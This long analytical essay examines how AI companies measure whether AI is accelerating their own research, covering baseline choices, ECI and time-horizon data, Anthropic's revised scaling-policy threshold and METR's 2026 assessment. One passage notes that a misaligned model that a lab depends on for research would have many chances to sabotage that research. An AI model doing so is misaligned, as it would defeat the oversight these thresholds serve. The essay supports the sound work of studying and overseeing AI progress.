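There is a good case for including this surge in the baseline if the threshold is meant to detect automated research. People developed the new methods, and research produces a major advance from time to time, so a baseline without one would be too low. The case is weaker if the threshold is meant to protect safety work, because the faster pace would then count as normal.

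### The prediction that the pace would fall back

The post *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, predicted that progress would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. At first, reinforcement learning used so little compute that companies could expand it cheaply. Epoch AI assumed that reinforcement learning for OpenAI's o3 used about 10 percent as much compute as the main training run. Three months later, xAI's presentation of Grok 4 implied that its reinforcement learning used as much compute as its main training run.

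If a company uses 10 percent as much compute for reinforcement learning as for the rest of training, it can do ten times as much reinforcement learning by raising its total training compute only 1.8-fold. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase requires 5.5 times the total. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only slightly faster than total training compute.

The post predicted that time horizons would be doubling every seven months again by 2027. But after two years of doubling every 3.5 months, horizons would remain about ten times as long as under the old trend, even after the pace slowed. That gain equals two extra years of progress at the old pace.

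The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months is almost the same as the 3.5 months in the post. Alexander Barry and Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI reported an ECI score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in mid-September. Epoch's trend line for reasoning models, fitted to releases up to June, projected just under 166 for that date.

The early evidence was more mixed for the 80 percent time horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. A commenter on the post thought this measure had returned to its old slope after o3. Todd found Claude Opus 4.6 on or slightly below trend at 80 percent, but slightly above it at 50 percent. A company could therefore have reached different conclusions about its pace in early 2026 depending on which success rate it used.

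The prediction for 2027 could still come true. The gains from reinforcement learning may also have faded despite the steady pace, with AI assistance making up the difference. In that case, AI assistance would have produced a large counterfactual speedup even though the pace stayed the same.

### Long baseline periods

A long baseline period reduces the effect of any single release, but it mixes slow and fast years and depends on old models that are hard to score. Epoch found only two usable ECI scores from 2019–2020, so it started its analysis in December 2021. The analysis therefore covers little more than the last two years of Anthropic's six-year baseline.

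The earliest scores are also very uncertain. The interval for Gopher, a DeepMind model from December 2021, runs from 82 to 110, a range about as large as the rise in the best score from February 2024 to November 2025.

METR's trend before 2023 depends on just three models: GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. METR did not run them on its newer tasks, partly because doing so would have required major changes to the software that lets models use tools. The "since 2019" trend for the new tasks therefore combines old measurements with new ones.

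Even the slow part of Epoch's record was uneven. The best score rose at about 17 points a year from Gopher to GPT-4 in March 2023, then by only 1.5 points in total over the next 13 months. The average of 8.3 points a year is about half the earlier pace and several times the later one.

If an analyst draws a line between two record-setting models, the slope therefore depends heavily on which model comes first. In the table, the earlier rate covers the period from each starting model to GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. The later rate, from GPT-4 Turbo to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, is 16.6 points a year whichever model comes first.

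| First model | Earlier rate (points a year) | Later rate divided by earlier rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher (December 2021) | 9.9 | 1.7x |
| GPT-3.5 (March 2022) | 4.2 | 4.0x |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.4 | 12x |

Using o1 (December 2024) as the last model raises the later rate to 21.8 points a year, which increases the first ratio from 1.7x to 2.2x.

Fitting a line through all the record-setting models reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Epoch's trend for non-reasoning models starts with GPT-4, so it leaves out the rapid gains of 2022. That helps explain why its ratio of 2.2 is higher than the 1.85 from the breakpoint analysis, even though fitting separate lines can count part of the improvement as a one-off jump.

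A long average can also produce poor forecasts. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra describes her forecast of the best time horizon at the end of 2026. The trend since 2019 implied a little less than 20 hours, and she raised her estimate to 24 in case the faster recent trend continued. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, up from 5 hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. That increase was more than half of the doublings she had expected for the whole year.

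A single release can also make progress look faster than it is. By November, Kinniment and colleagues had measured horizons of up to 27 hours, close to Cotra's original estimate. The tasks had changed, so the comparison is rough, but a forecaster who assumed that progress would continue at the pace of the early jump would have expected much longer horizons.

### Short baseline periods

A single year has the opposite problem because it contains few important releases. Only six models set a new ECI record in 2024, and o1 came out two weeks before the year ended. The table shows five ways to calculate the pace of progress in 2024, mostly from Epoch AI's newer scores.

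| How the analyst measures 2024 | Points a year | Speedup at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the best score from the end of 2023 to the end of 2024 | 16.5 | 0.85x |
| The same, if o1 had come out in January 2025 | 10.5 | 1.3x |
| A line fitted to the six record-setting models | 21 | 0.7x |
| Epoch's two lines with an April 2024 breakpoint | 13.6 | 1.0x |
| Epoch's trend for non-reasoning models | 6.4 | 2.2x |

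All five except the second are defensible descriptions of the pace in 2024. The second shows how much the measured pace depends on one release date. The best score rose by 12.4 points in 2025, a quarter less than in 2024. If o1 had been delayed until January 2025, the gain in 2025 would have been 18.4 points, about three-quarters more than the resulting smaller gain in 2024.

This matters for OpenAI because the company made both GPT-4 and o1, the best models at the start and end of its baseline year. If OpenAI measured its 5x threshold in ECI points, the required pace would be about 82 points a year, or about 52 if it had released o1 two weeks later.

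Over a short baseline for one company, catching up can also look like acceleration. Todd suggested catching up as an explanation for Anthropic's gains in early 2026, since its models had been behind on the ECI. From May 2025 to June 2026, the best score among Anthropic's public models rose 18.6 points a year, while the best score from any company rose 14.7. Anthropic started the period four points behind and ended it in the lead, so it could no longer gain by catching up.

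*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* reports that Anthropic's own test for acceleration also compares two connected lines, so it has similar weaknesses. Bot Mutiny reported that METR's estimate for Anthropic ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x, depending on the analysis choices.

No available period is long, steady and free of substantial AI assistance. The slower years before April 2024 have too few good scores. The faster period before coding agents lasted only about ten months, from Epoch's breakpoint to the release of Claude Code in February 2025. Extending it to the end of 2025 would add more models but also more AI-assisted research. If a company publishes its baseline rate before measuring its current rate, it at least cannot choose the first model or the breakpoint to fit the result.

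### Whether an ECI point always means the same amount of progress

All these comparisons assume that one ECI point represents as much progress in 2020 as in 2026. Epoch sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. It then uses a statistical model to score other AI models from their results on benchmarks of varying difficulty.

The ECI puts AI models in a sensible order, but the distances between their scores depend on the statistical model's assumptions. Gregory Lewis's *General capability* (2026) compares the ECI to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 need not be the same gain in intelligence as a rise from 115 to 130. Lewis also points out that the benchmarks depend partly on the AI models they are meant to measure. If each ECI point before April 2024 represented 1.85 times as much progress as each point after it, the acceleration Epoch reports would disappear.

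Time horizons use a more familiar unit, but they have a similar problem. GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds in 2019, and it isn't obvious that going from two seconds to four is as much progress as going from 13 hours to 26. During 2024, the best models passed through most of the easy range that Fithian found, from about 2 to 30 minutes (METR put GPT-4 at about 4 minutes and o1 at 39), so a baseline from that year in particular is probably too high.

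This can't explain the whole acceleration in time horizons. Fithian found that outside the easy range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of task length. The best models' time horizons had passed the easy range by the end of 2024, and they have continued to double much faster than once every seven months.

Progress on benchmarks may also differ from progress on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolated time horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

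A constant gap like that would not affect a speedup, because it would cancel out when comparing the two periods. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicted. If that continues, a company that measures progress on its own work could be well below a threshold it has already crossed on benchmarks. To calculate the speedup on its own work, the company would need comparable records of real work from the baseline period.

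## Anthropic's replacement of fixed dates with a pre-automation rate

Since July 8, 2026, Anthropic has compared its current pace of progress with its pace before AI contributed significantly to research, rather than with its pace in named years. The company no longer has to defend a choice of years, but it must judge when AI's contribution became significant and how fast it would be progressing today without AI.

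### The rule in version 3.4

To meet the speedup part of the rule, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at double each of two rates. One is the counterfactual rate, the pace it would expect today without significant AI contributions. The other is the fastest extended pace it has seen without such contributions, where "extended" means at least three model generations. If e is the expected rate and f is the fastest past rate, the current rate g has to satisfy:

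g ≥ 2 × max(e, f)

Suppose e is 10 index points a year and f is 14. The company then crosses the threshold at 28 points a year. If it bought enough computing power to raise e to 16, the threshold would rise to 32.

A doubling of the pace meets the threshold only if automated research or engineering plausibly caused a substantial part of it, as opposed to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. Anthropic therefore can't dismiss a doubling just because its cause is unclear, but it could argue that further acceleration is unlikely.

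That argument depends on how one reads the words "such that", which join the cause to the further acceleration. A company that jumped to 2x and stayed there has crossed the threshold if the words only describe what Anthropic expects to follow from automation, but not if they introduce a separate condition. The two readings could give opposite answers if Anthropic's record shows a single jump followed by a steady pace, as nostalgebraist interprets it. They give the same answer if acceleration compounds, as Cotra expects.

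The rule also doesn't name an index of "AI aggregate capabilities" or specify whether the capabilities are Anthropic's or the whole field's. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's estimate of a 1.9x speedup for Anthropic fell to 1.4x when METR included models from all developers. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

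Short summaries of the rule tend to omit parts of it. SiliconANGLE quoted Anthropic's own shorthand, "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates", which omits the required cause of the doubling. Under that wording, a company that doubled its pace by buying far more chips would cross the threshold, but it would not under the full rule. Cotra's summary includes the cause and the fastest past rate but omits the expected rate.

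### What changed in April and July

On April 2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced the 2018–2024 baseline with the expected rate alone. Versions 3.2 and 3.3, later that spring, did not change this threshold. In July, Anthropic added the fastest past rate and the three-generation minimum. In the final condition, it also replaced a trend that "could lead" to greater acceleration with one that "seems likely to lead" to it.

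The July version partly restores a historical baseline. f excludes any period after AI contributions count as significant, so it can't keep rising the way a rolling baseline does. But f is a peak rate, whereas the old baseline was an average. In Epoch AI's data, the best ECI score rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 afterwards. Doubling the earlier rate gives 16.6 points a year, while doubling the later one gives 31, or 3.7 times the earlier rate. The true f may be somewhat lower than 15.5, because the later period runs to the end of 2025 and includes months when coding agents were already in use.

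The higher bar prevents a company from crossing the threshold by repeating its best work from before automation. The acceleration that Epoch AI linked to reasoning models brought the pace to 1.9x on the old baseline with little help from AI. Under the new rule, that acceleration raises f instead.

Because progress must now be double both rates, the July change could only make the threshold harder to cross. It took effect one week before July 15, the cut-off date for Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which was the first to apply the new rule. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls the new wording "harder to parse but fine". He objects instead to the general practice. He expects AI companies to change or work around a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He would let them loosen a rule on good evidence, but wants a much higher bar for changes that respond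 to an approaching event.

### When AI only offsets a slowdown

Anthropic made the July change because people had asked about a company whose progress is steady or slowing, but still much faster than it would be without AI. Anthropic reasoned that if the slowdown from other causes kept cancelling out AI's growing help, the pace of progress would probably stay the same. It wants the threshold to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which better AI speeds up further AI improvement. It also acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

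The table shows an invented company going through such a slowdown. Ideas get harder to find until year 5, when the rate without AI stops falling. AI's help grows throughout.

| Year | Rate without AI (points a year) | Actual rate (points a year) | Counterfactual speedup | Historical speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1x | 1x |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 1.25x | 1x |
| 3 | 6.25 | 10 | 1.6x | 1x |
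| 4 | 5 | 10 | 2x | 1x |
| 5 | 4 | 10 | 2.5x | 1x |
| 6 | 4 | 12.8 | 3.2x | 1.3x |
| 7 | 4 | 16 | 4x | 1.6x |
| 8 | 4 | 20 | 5x | 2x |

Under version 3.1, the company reaches double the expected rate in year 4. Under version 3.4, it must also reach 20 points a year, double the 10 it achieved before AI mattered, and it doesn't do that until year 8.

A pattern like the first half of this table is plausible if, as Cotra argues, AI has to help more and more just to keep the pace steady. She estimates that AI would initially have to make researchers 4 to 9 times as productive to double overall progress, and perhaps 10 times as productive to hold the doubled pace for several months. She considers the 10x figure very uncertain, though it is close to the 12x that Anthropic's staff informally report.

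Anthropic's choice makes sense if the aim is to give safety work enough time, because safety teams in year 5 have as long to prepare for each advance as they had in year 1. But they have less warning of what comes next. By then AI contributes 6 of the 10 points, and the pace is steady only because two strong trends happen to cancel out. When one of them stops, the pace doubles in three years. Version 3.1 would have given four years' notice. Version 3.4 could also give some notice, because an expected doubling counts, but only if Anthropic foresees the end of the slowdown.

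A company in year 5 also depends on AI for most of its progress, so a misaligned model would have many chances to sabotage research. Anthropic addresses that danger with a separate threshold for models that have extensive access to sensitive systems and could plausibly do lasting damage. The staff-replacement part of the automated-research threshold would also still apply even if the pace of progress were steady.

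### Choosing the fastest past rate

The fastest stretch in any record is likely to be partly luck. Suppose a company releases a model every six months, and six successive models gain 3, 5, 8, 6, 2 and 6 points. The average pace is 10 points a year, but the best single release implies 16 and the best run of three implies 12.7. Doubling these rates gives thresholds of 20, 32 and 25.3 points a year. Requiring at least three generations removes more than half of the excess, but the threshold is still about a quarter higher than one based on the average. If the company's pace doubles every 18 months, it reaches that higher threshold six months later.

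Anthropic doesn't define a model generation. If point releases count, Claude 3, 3.5 and 3.7 are three generations released within a year, between March 2024 and February 2025. If only whole numbers count, the last three generations are Claude 2, 3 and 4, released over 22 months from July 2023 to May 2025. Epoch's two slopes imply that the industry's best score rose by about 14.8 points a year over the shorter period and 12.6 over the longer one. Doubling those rates gives about 30 and 25 points a year.

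The longer period also ends three months after Claude Code arrived, so Anthropic might have to exclude part of it. The rule includes no test for when AI contributions became significant, and the company's own account suggests more than one date. Anthropic says its engineers' output began to climb faster in 2025, when Claude started running code itself, and again in 2026, when models started working on their own for longer.

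The later AI contributions become significant, the higher the threshold can be. Suppose the company from the earlier worked example, which gained 14 points in 2024 and has since doubled its pace every 18 months, has three model generations a year. If AI contributions became significant at the start of 2025, f is 14 and the company crosses the threshold in July 2026. If they became significant a year later, f is the 2025 average of 17.8 and the company crosses in January 2027. A company that wanted to avoid the threshold would therefore have a reason to keep describing AI's contribution as minor.

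### Estimating the expected rate

Nobody can observe e, the rate of progress without AI, and Anthropic's policy doesn't specifically require the company to publish its estimate. Under version 3.1, that estimate alone decided the matter. A company gaining 24 points a year would be at 2x if it expected 12 points without AI, but at only 1.6x if it expected 15.

Adding f, the fastest past rate, makes the forecast e less important. If f is 14, the company has to reach 28 points a year whether it expects 8, 12 or 14 without AI. The forecast affects the result only when e is higher than f, that is, when the company believes it would exceed the fastest past rate even without AI.

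That belief is plausible for Anthropic, whose spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year. By the earlier rough calculation from METR's figures, Anthropic's pace without AI would now be about 1.18 times its pace before October 2025. A company could also raise its own threshold by overestimating how much its extra chips and staff would have achieved without AI.

The evidence for such estimates is weak. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and concluded that a survey of how staff used the company's models provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarse questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence from after the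 model's release. Estimates from code output, such as Kwa's, avoid some of these problems but depend on a disputed model of how research works.

### Historical and counterfactual tests compared

The next table applies three tests, each with a multiplier of two, to four invented cases. In each case, the company averaged 8 points a year in 2018–2024, and its fastest extended pace before significant AI contributions was 14 points a year.

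| What happens | Actual rate | Rate without AI | Fixed 2018–2024 baseline | Purely counterfactual test | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People discover a better training method | 17 | 16 | 2.1x, crossed | 1.1x | 1.1x |
| AI offsets a slowdown | 14 | 7 | 1.8x | 2x, crossed | 1x |
| AI doubles an otherwise steady pace | 28 | 14 | 3.5x, crossed | 2x, crossed | 2x, crossed |
| Extra compute and AI both speed up progress | 32 | 20 | 4x, crossed | 1.6x | 1.6x |

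The fixed baseline detects fast progress from any cause. The alarm in the first row is false if the threshold is meant to detect automation, but correct if it is meant to protect safety work. Only the purely counterfactual test detects the heavy reliance on AI in the second row. Version 3.4 gives the fewest alarms because it requires both comparisons to agree.

The last row shows the drawback of that caution. Progress is 2.3 times as fast as in any earlier extended period, so safety teams have less than half as much time for each advance as before. AI is responsible for 12 of the 32 points. Yet the company doesn't cross Anthropic's threshold, because its extra compute would have sped up progress anyway.

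The fixed baseline is the easiest for outsiders to check, though few good scores exist from its early years and companies don't release all their models. According to Mowshowitz, adding recent internal models raised the estimated speedup at Anthropic from about 1.7x to 1.9x.

A counterfactual speedup is hard to check even with inside access to a company. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and saw internal data on training and benchmarks, but could still only guess at AI's share of the acceleration. Anthropic later redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, though METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Companies may therefore often have strong reasons to keep the best evidence of a dangerous speedup secret.

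Anthropic's policy doesn't guarantee an outside check when the company judges that no model has crossed the threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic must commission an external review if it concludes that a model has crossed the threshold and then redacts so much of the Risk Report that readers can't assess its conclusions, so wrongly concluding that no model has crossed would not trigger this requirement. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, can request a review at any time, but Mowshowitz noted that it had not requested one for the August report. At least 200 employees must receive the full report, and staff can report suspected violations anonymously.

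### An absolute trigger

One critic proposed a two-month time horizon as the trigger for OpenAI. This trigger requires neither a past rate nor a forecast. Kinniment and colleagues measured horizons of up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026. Two months of full-time work is about 335 hours, which is 3.6 doublings from 27 hours. At their estimated pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach the trigger around December 2027, or around the start of 2029 at the older pace of one every seven months.

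This trigger therefore catches dangerous capabilities that arrive without any acceleration, which all the speedup tests miss. But it responds more slowly than they do to a sudden acceleration. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months tomorrow, progress would immediately be twice as fast, but models would still take about six and a half months to reach the trigger.

In principle, any evaluator with access to a company's best models could check the result. But Kinniment and colleagues warn that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure, and measuring a two-month horizon requires very long tasks. Having three skilled people attempt each of 30 two-month tasks would take 15 years of combined work.

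An absolute trigger is also more sensitive to errors that cancel out of a speedup. If every measured horizon is twice the true one, the trigger comes 3.6 months too early. A 33-fold error, as large as the gap Naam found between benchmark extrapolations and OpenAI's internal horizon, would move the date by about a year and a half.

Anthropic could make the historical half of its rule almost as easy to check as a fixed baseline by publishing f, the index and models it used to calculate f, and the date when it thinks AI's contribution became significant. It would then need to defend its forecast of e only when that forecast raised the threshold.

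## How the thresholds were judged in 2026

In August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace of progress. METR then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and estimated that its models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. On November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold. Because METR's estimate is so close to two, whether the threshold was met depends on the baseline. Measured against 2018–2024, the same progress is about 3.5 times as fast.

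### The February risk report

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models automating research was very low. Its policy still included the 2018–2024 baseline, but the argument was about whether the models could take over research rather than how fast research was progressing.

METR reviewed the report and found the evidence inadequate. It would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied on that evidence alone. Besides criticising the staff survey, METR objected that Anthropic had missed the possibility that research could accelerate greatly before it was fully automated. A speedup threshold is meant to detect this, since a company can double its pace while people still direct all the work. METR still accepted that the risk was very low, because its own tests and the lack of public reports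 of Opus 4.6 automating any key field suggested that the model was not capable enough.

Much of the evidence was also private. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied on the survey, internal research tests, and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. Monitoring for acceleration requires a baseline, which readers can't check without seeing the monitoring.

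### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

By the time Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April, it had replaced the 2018–2024 baseline with the rate of progress it would expect without significant help from AI. The model scored above the company's earlier trend. Anthropic attributed the gain to specific advances that human researchers made without meaningful help from the models then available, according to a passage quoted in a Hacker News thread started by andsoitis. It said it would watch whether the acceleration continued and whether AI was contributing.

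Under the April rule, that explanation was enough to keep Anthropic below the threshold. Suppose a human discovery raises a company's pace from 15 to 25 index points a year. The expected rate without AI rises to 25 as well, so the counterfactual speedup is 1x. The same discovery produces a speedup of 3x when the baseline is the pace from 2018 to early 2024, which Epoch AI's data suggest was 8.3 points a year.

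The staff's own estimates were harder to square with this explanation. They had reported a median fourfold gain in output, which Anthropic called "consistent with our own internal experience of the model". In his article for Redwood Research, Greenblatt wrote that, taken literally, this would make Anthropic indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee work four times as fast without it, including in meetings and while thinking. He thought this very unlikely. A fourfold gain would also imply the 1.75x speedup in overall progress calculated earlier, which hardly fits Anthropic's description of AI's effect as "well short of" a doubling. For both reasons, the staff's figure was probably too high.

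People outside the company looked for acceleration in other data. Todd examined the combined revenue of leading AI companies other than Google, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. On a logarithmic scale, growth in 2026 was 1.8 times as fast as in 2024. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing at a fairly steady 3–4x a year and Anthropic's at about 10x, so the total sped up largely because Anthropic became a bigger part of it. An index of the best model from any company can also speed up when a company whose models are improving faster takes the lead.

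### The August report

Anthropic's next Risk Report applied version 3.4 of the policy to its models as of July 15. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true speedup exceeded two.

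METR read the private version and calculated a speedup of 1.97x from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been a more informative description than "less than two". METR was right, because the gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the likely error. A baseline rate only 1.5 percent lower would have raised the speedup to 2x, and changing one model in the baseline can easily shift the rate that much.

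Version 3.4 also counts expected doublings, and a company at 1.97x would expect to pass 2x if it expected any further acceleration. Anthropic could conclude that it had not crossed the threshold only if it believed that the indicator was too high, that the pace would stop rising, or that one of the rule's other conditions was not met. METR later judged it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold.

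Anthropic also estimated its speedup in the system cards published with its new models. Mowshowitz reports estimates of at least 1.5x in the late-September card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7x in the card for a Haiku model. These figures don't show a decline since August, because the first is a minimum and the 1.97x came from a different indicator.

### METR's assessment of November 5

Between August 12 and October 29, METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff working at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They did not ask to use the unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the work.

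Under the arrangement, Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that criticising Anthropic's redactions could affect METR's own access to companies in future.

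The internal records included the date each model became available to most employees, which let METR place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. Mixing internal access dates with public release dates could create a false speedup. If an analyst dated older models by their public release and the newest one by internal access two months before its release, a year's progress would seem to have taken ten months, which is 20 percent faster.

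METR's public estimates compare Anthropic's pace since October 2025 with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Analysis | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from AECI scores | 1.9x (95% confidence interval 1.5x–2.8x) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1x–2.9x |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4x |
| Overall judgment of most of the team | About 2x; 1.3x or 3x would not be surprising |

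The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. METR got the wider range when it changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The public scores therefore can't show whether the pace stayed almost steady or nearly tripled. METR also based its overall judgment on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

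METR warned that Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow before October 2025. If the baseline pace was 10 percent below normal, the speedup over a normal pace is 1.7x rather than 1.9x. Scores on Anthropic's benchmarks are also nearing the maximum, which makes recent gains harder to measure. All the scores come from well-specified tasks, so progress on more open-ended work could be faster or slower.

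Sources differ on the baseline dates. Cotra describes the earlier period as the "previous twelve months", but Bot Mutiny, Brinsa and Mowshowitz all give March 2024 to October 2025, which is about 19 months. The longer period starts with the release of Claude 3. Claude Code was available for about eight months of it, which is less than half of the 19 months but would be two-thirds of a twelve-month baseline.

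### One jump or a lasting change

A model that is much better than its predecessor can steepen a fitted line even if progress then returns to its old pace. Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could fit this pattern, with a single jump at Mythos. METR found that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change in pace more plausible.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found a compromise that also fits well. Progress jumped at Mythos, whose models are larger than the Opus models before them, and then continued at 1.63 times the earlier pace. The jump would count towards METR's average of 1.9x but would not happen again. On this reading, Anthropic has accelerated but has not reached a sustained 2x.

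The unreleased models may also provide less evidence than the same number of independent models would. Two of them share dates with public models and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, so dprkay believes they are other versions of the same models. At the new pace of about 29 points a year, a gain of that size takes about three weeks.

### How much of the speedup came from AI

METR guessed that about 80 percent of the acceleration in October 2026 came from AI, but thought that other factors had played a large role in late 2025.

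Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed to the speedup. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason. The staff's estimate that AI made them 12 times faster came from informal polls in which they voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. METR also found that AI working on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

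Kwa's figures for code output allow a separate check. By the earlier calculation, they imply that AI made overall progress about 1.2 times as fast in the last quarter of 2025, 1.4 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 1.5 times in the second. If the actual pace was 1.9 times the old pace throughout, the pace without AI in the last quarter of 2025 was 1.9 / 1.2, or about 1.6, so AI explains about 35 percent of that quarter's acceleration. The same method gives 60 percent and 70 percent for the next two quarters.

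These shares fit METR's account of an acceleration that began mostly for other reasons and came to depend on AI. The shares are rough because they are based on the code figures, and Anthropic itself calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

nostalgebraist offers an explanation that needs no help from AI. The industry's acceleration in 2024 was really an acceleration at OpenAI, which introduced reasoning models first. Anthropic's pace did not change that year. In late 2025, Anthropic's pace roughly doubled too, and it caught up with OpenAI. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor, so nostalgebraist asks why anyone should credit AI with the second speedup when nobody credited it with the first. Anthropic may simply have begun large-scale reinforcement learning later.

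This is a good explanation of how the acceleration began, and METR partly agrees. It is harder to explain why the pace stayed high. If the gains from reinforcement learning were already fading, AI assistance may have sustained the pace at Anthropic. But OpenAI's faster pace lasted well over a year with much less AI assistance, so Anthropic's could have too. METR's estimates of algorithmic progress might help decide between the two explanations, but they are among the evidence Anthropic redacted.

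The threshold depends heavily on how much of Anthropic's acceleration AI caused. If AI caused all of it, the threshold stays at 2x the old pace. If Anthropic would have reached 1.9 times its old pace without AI, version 3.4 requires it to double that pace, which raises the threshold to 3.8x.

### The same progress on other baselines

Public data are good enough to roughly recalculate Anthropic's speedup on the fixed baselines. The table uses the baseline rates estimated earlier from Epoch AI's two slopes: 8.3 ECI points a year for early 2018 to early 2024, 9.4 for 2020–2024 and 13.6 for 2024. These rates are for the industry's best model, because Anthropic did not exist in 2018. The same slopes give about 15.1 points a year for METR's baseline period.

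The present rates come from different sources. On METR's chart, as dprkay reads it, Anthropic's AECI scores have risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025. Dividing this by Epoch's rates assumes that an AECI point equals an ECI point. This assumption has some support because a 1.9x speedup to 29 points a year implies an earlier pace of about 15.3, close to the industry's 15.1 on Epoch's scale. The second row multiplies that 15.1 by METR's 1.4x. The last two rows use Epoch's scores for public models.

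| Models measured | Present rate (points a year) | Early 2018 to early 2024 | 2020–2024 | 2024 | METR's baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, including unreleased models | 29 | 3.5x | 3.1x | 2.1x | 1.9x |
| All developers, in METR's analysis | 21 | 2.5x | 2.2x | 1.6x | 1.4x |
| Anthropic's public models, May 2025 to June 2026 | 18.6 | 2.2x | 2.0x | 1.4x | 1.2x |
| Best public model, since September 2024 | 14 | 1.7x | 1.5x | 1.0x | 0.9x |

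Anthropic is well past 2x on the oldest baseline. Even METR's lowest estimate, 1.1x, converts to about 2.0x, though the assumptions behind that estimate might also change the older rates. If Anthropic had measured progress in AECI points, its August statement would therefore have been wrong on the baseline it dropped in April.

On the 2024 baseline, the result is too close to call. Anthropic's speedup is 2.1x if the baseline is the rate from Epoch's two lines, and 1.8x if it is the actual rise in the best score during 2024, which was 16.5 points. On the 2020–2024 baseline, the result depends mostly on whether unreleased models count. Anthropic's public models reach 1.98x, just below the threshold, but including unreleased models puts the figure far above it.

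If Anthropic's pace changed only once, in October 2025, the baseline determines whether the company crossed the threshold but hardly affects when. Its rate rose from about 15 points a year to about 29, crossing every threshold in between at once. A 2x threshold is 16.6 points a year using the oldest baseline and 27.2 using the 2024 baseline, so Anthropic crossed both in October 2025. AI probably explained only about a third of the acceleration at that point, so a threshold with a fixed baseline and no condition about the cause would have triggered safeguards mostly because of human research.

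Time horizons give a similar result for the whole industry. *METR Time Horizons* puts growth at about 10x a year in early 2026, compared with about 3x before 2024, which is a speedup of 2.1x on a logarithmic scale. There is no speedup relative to the trend since 2024.

METR's own baseline includes AI assistance, so the speedup measured against it needs a correction. If AI raised Anthropic's pace by 5 percent in 2024 and its effect then grew steadily to 20 percent by October 2025, the average effect over the baseline period was about 9 percent. The 1.9x speedup then becomes about 2.1x relative to the pace without AI. The correction is small compared with METR's uncertainty but large enough to move the central estimate across the threshold.

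### The case that Anthropic had already crossed

The day after METR published its assessment, Cotra argued that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the redacted evidence. She reasoned that for a year progress had been about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace was continuing.

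METR's other findings support part of this case. Version 3.4 requires a trend that seems likely to bring greater acceleration, and Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to this over the next year. An 80 percent contribution from AI would also easily count as a substantial part of the cause.

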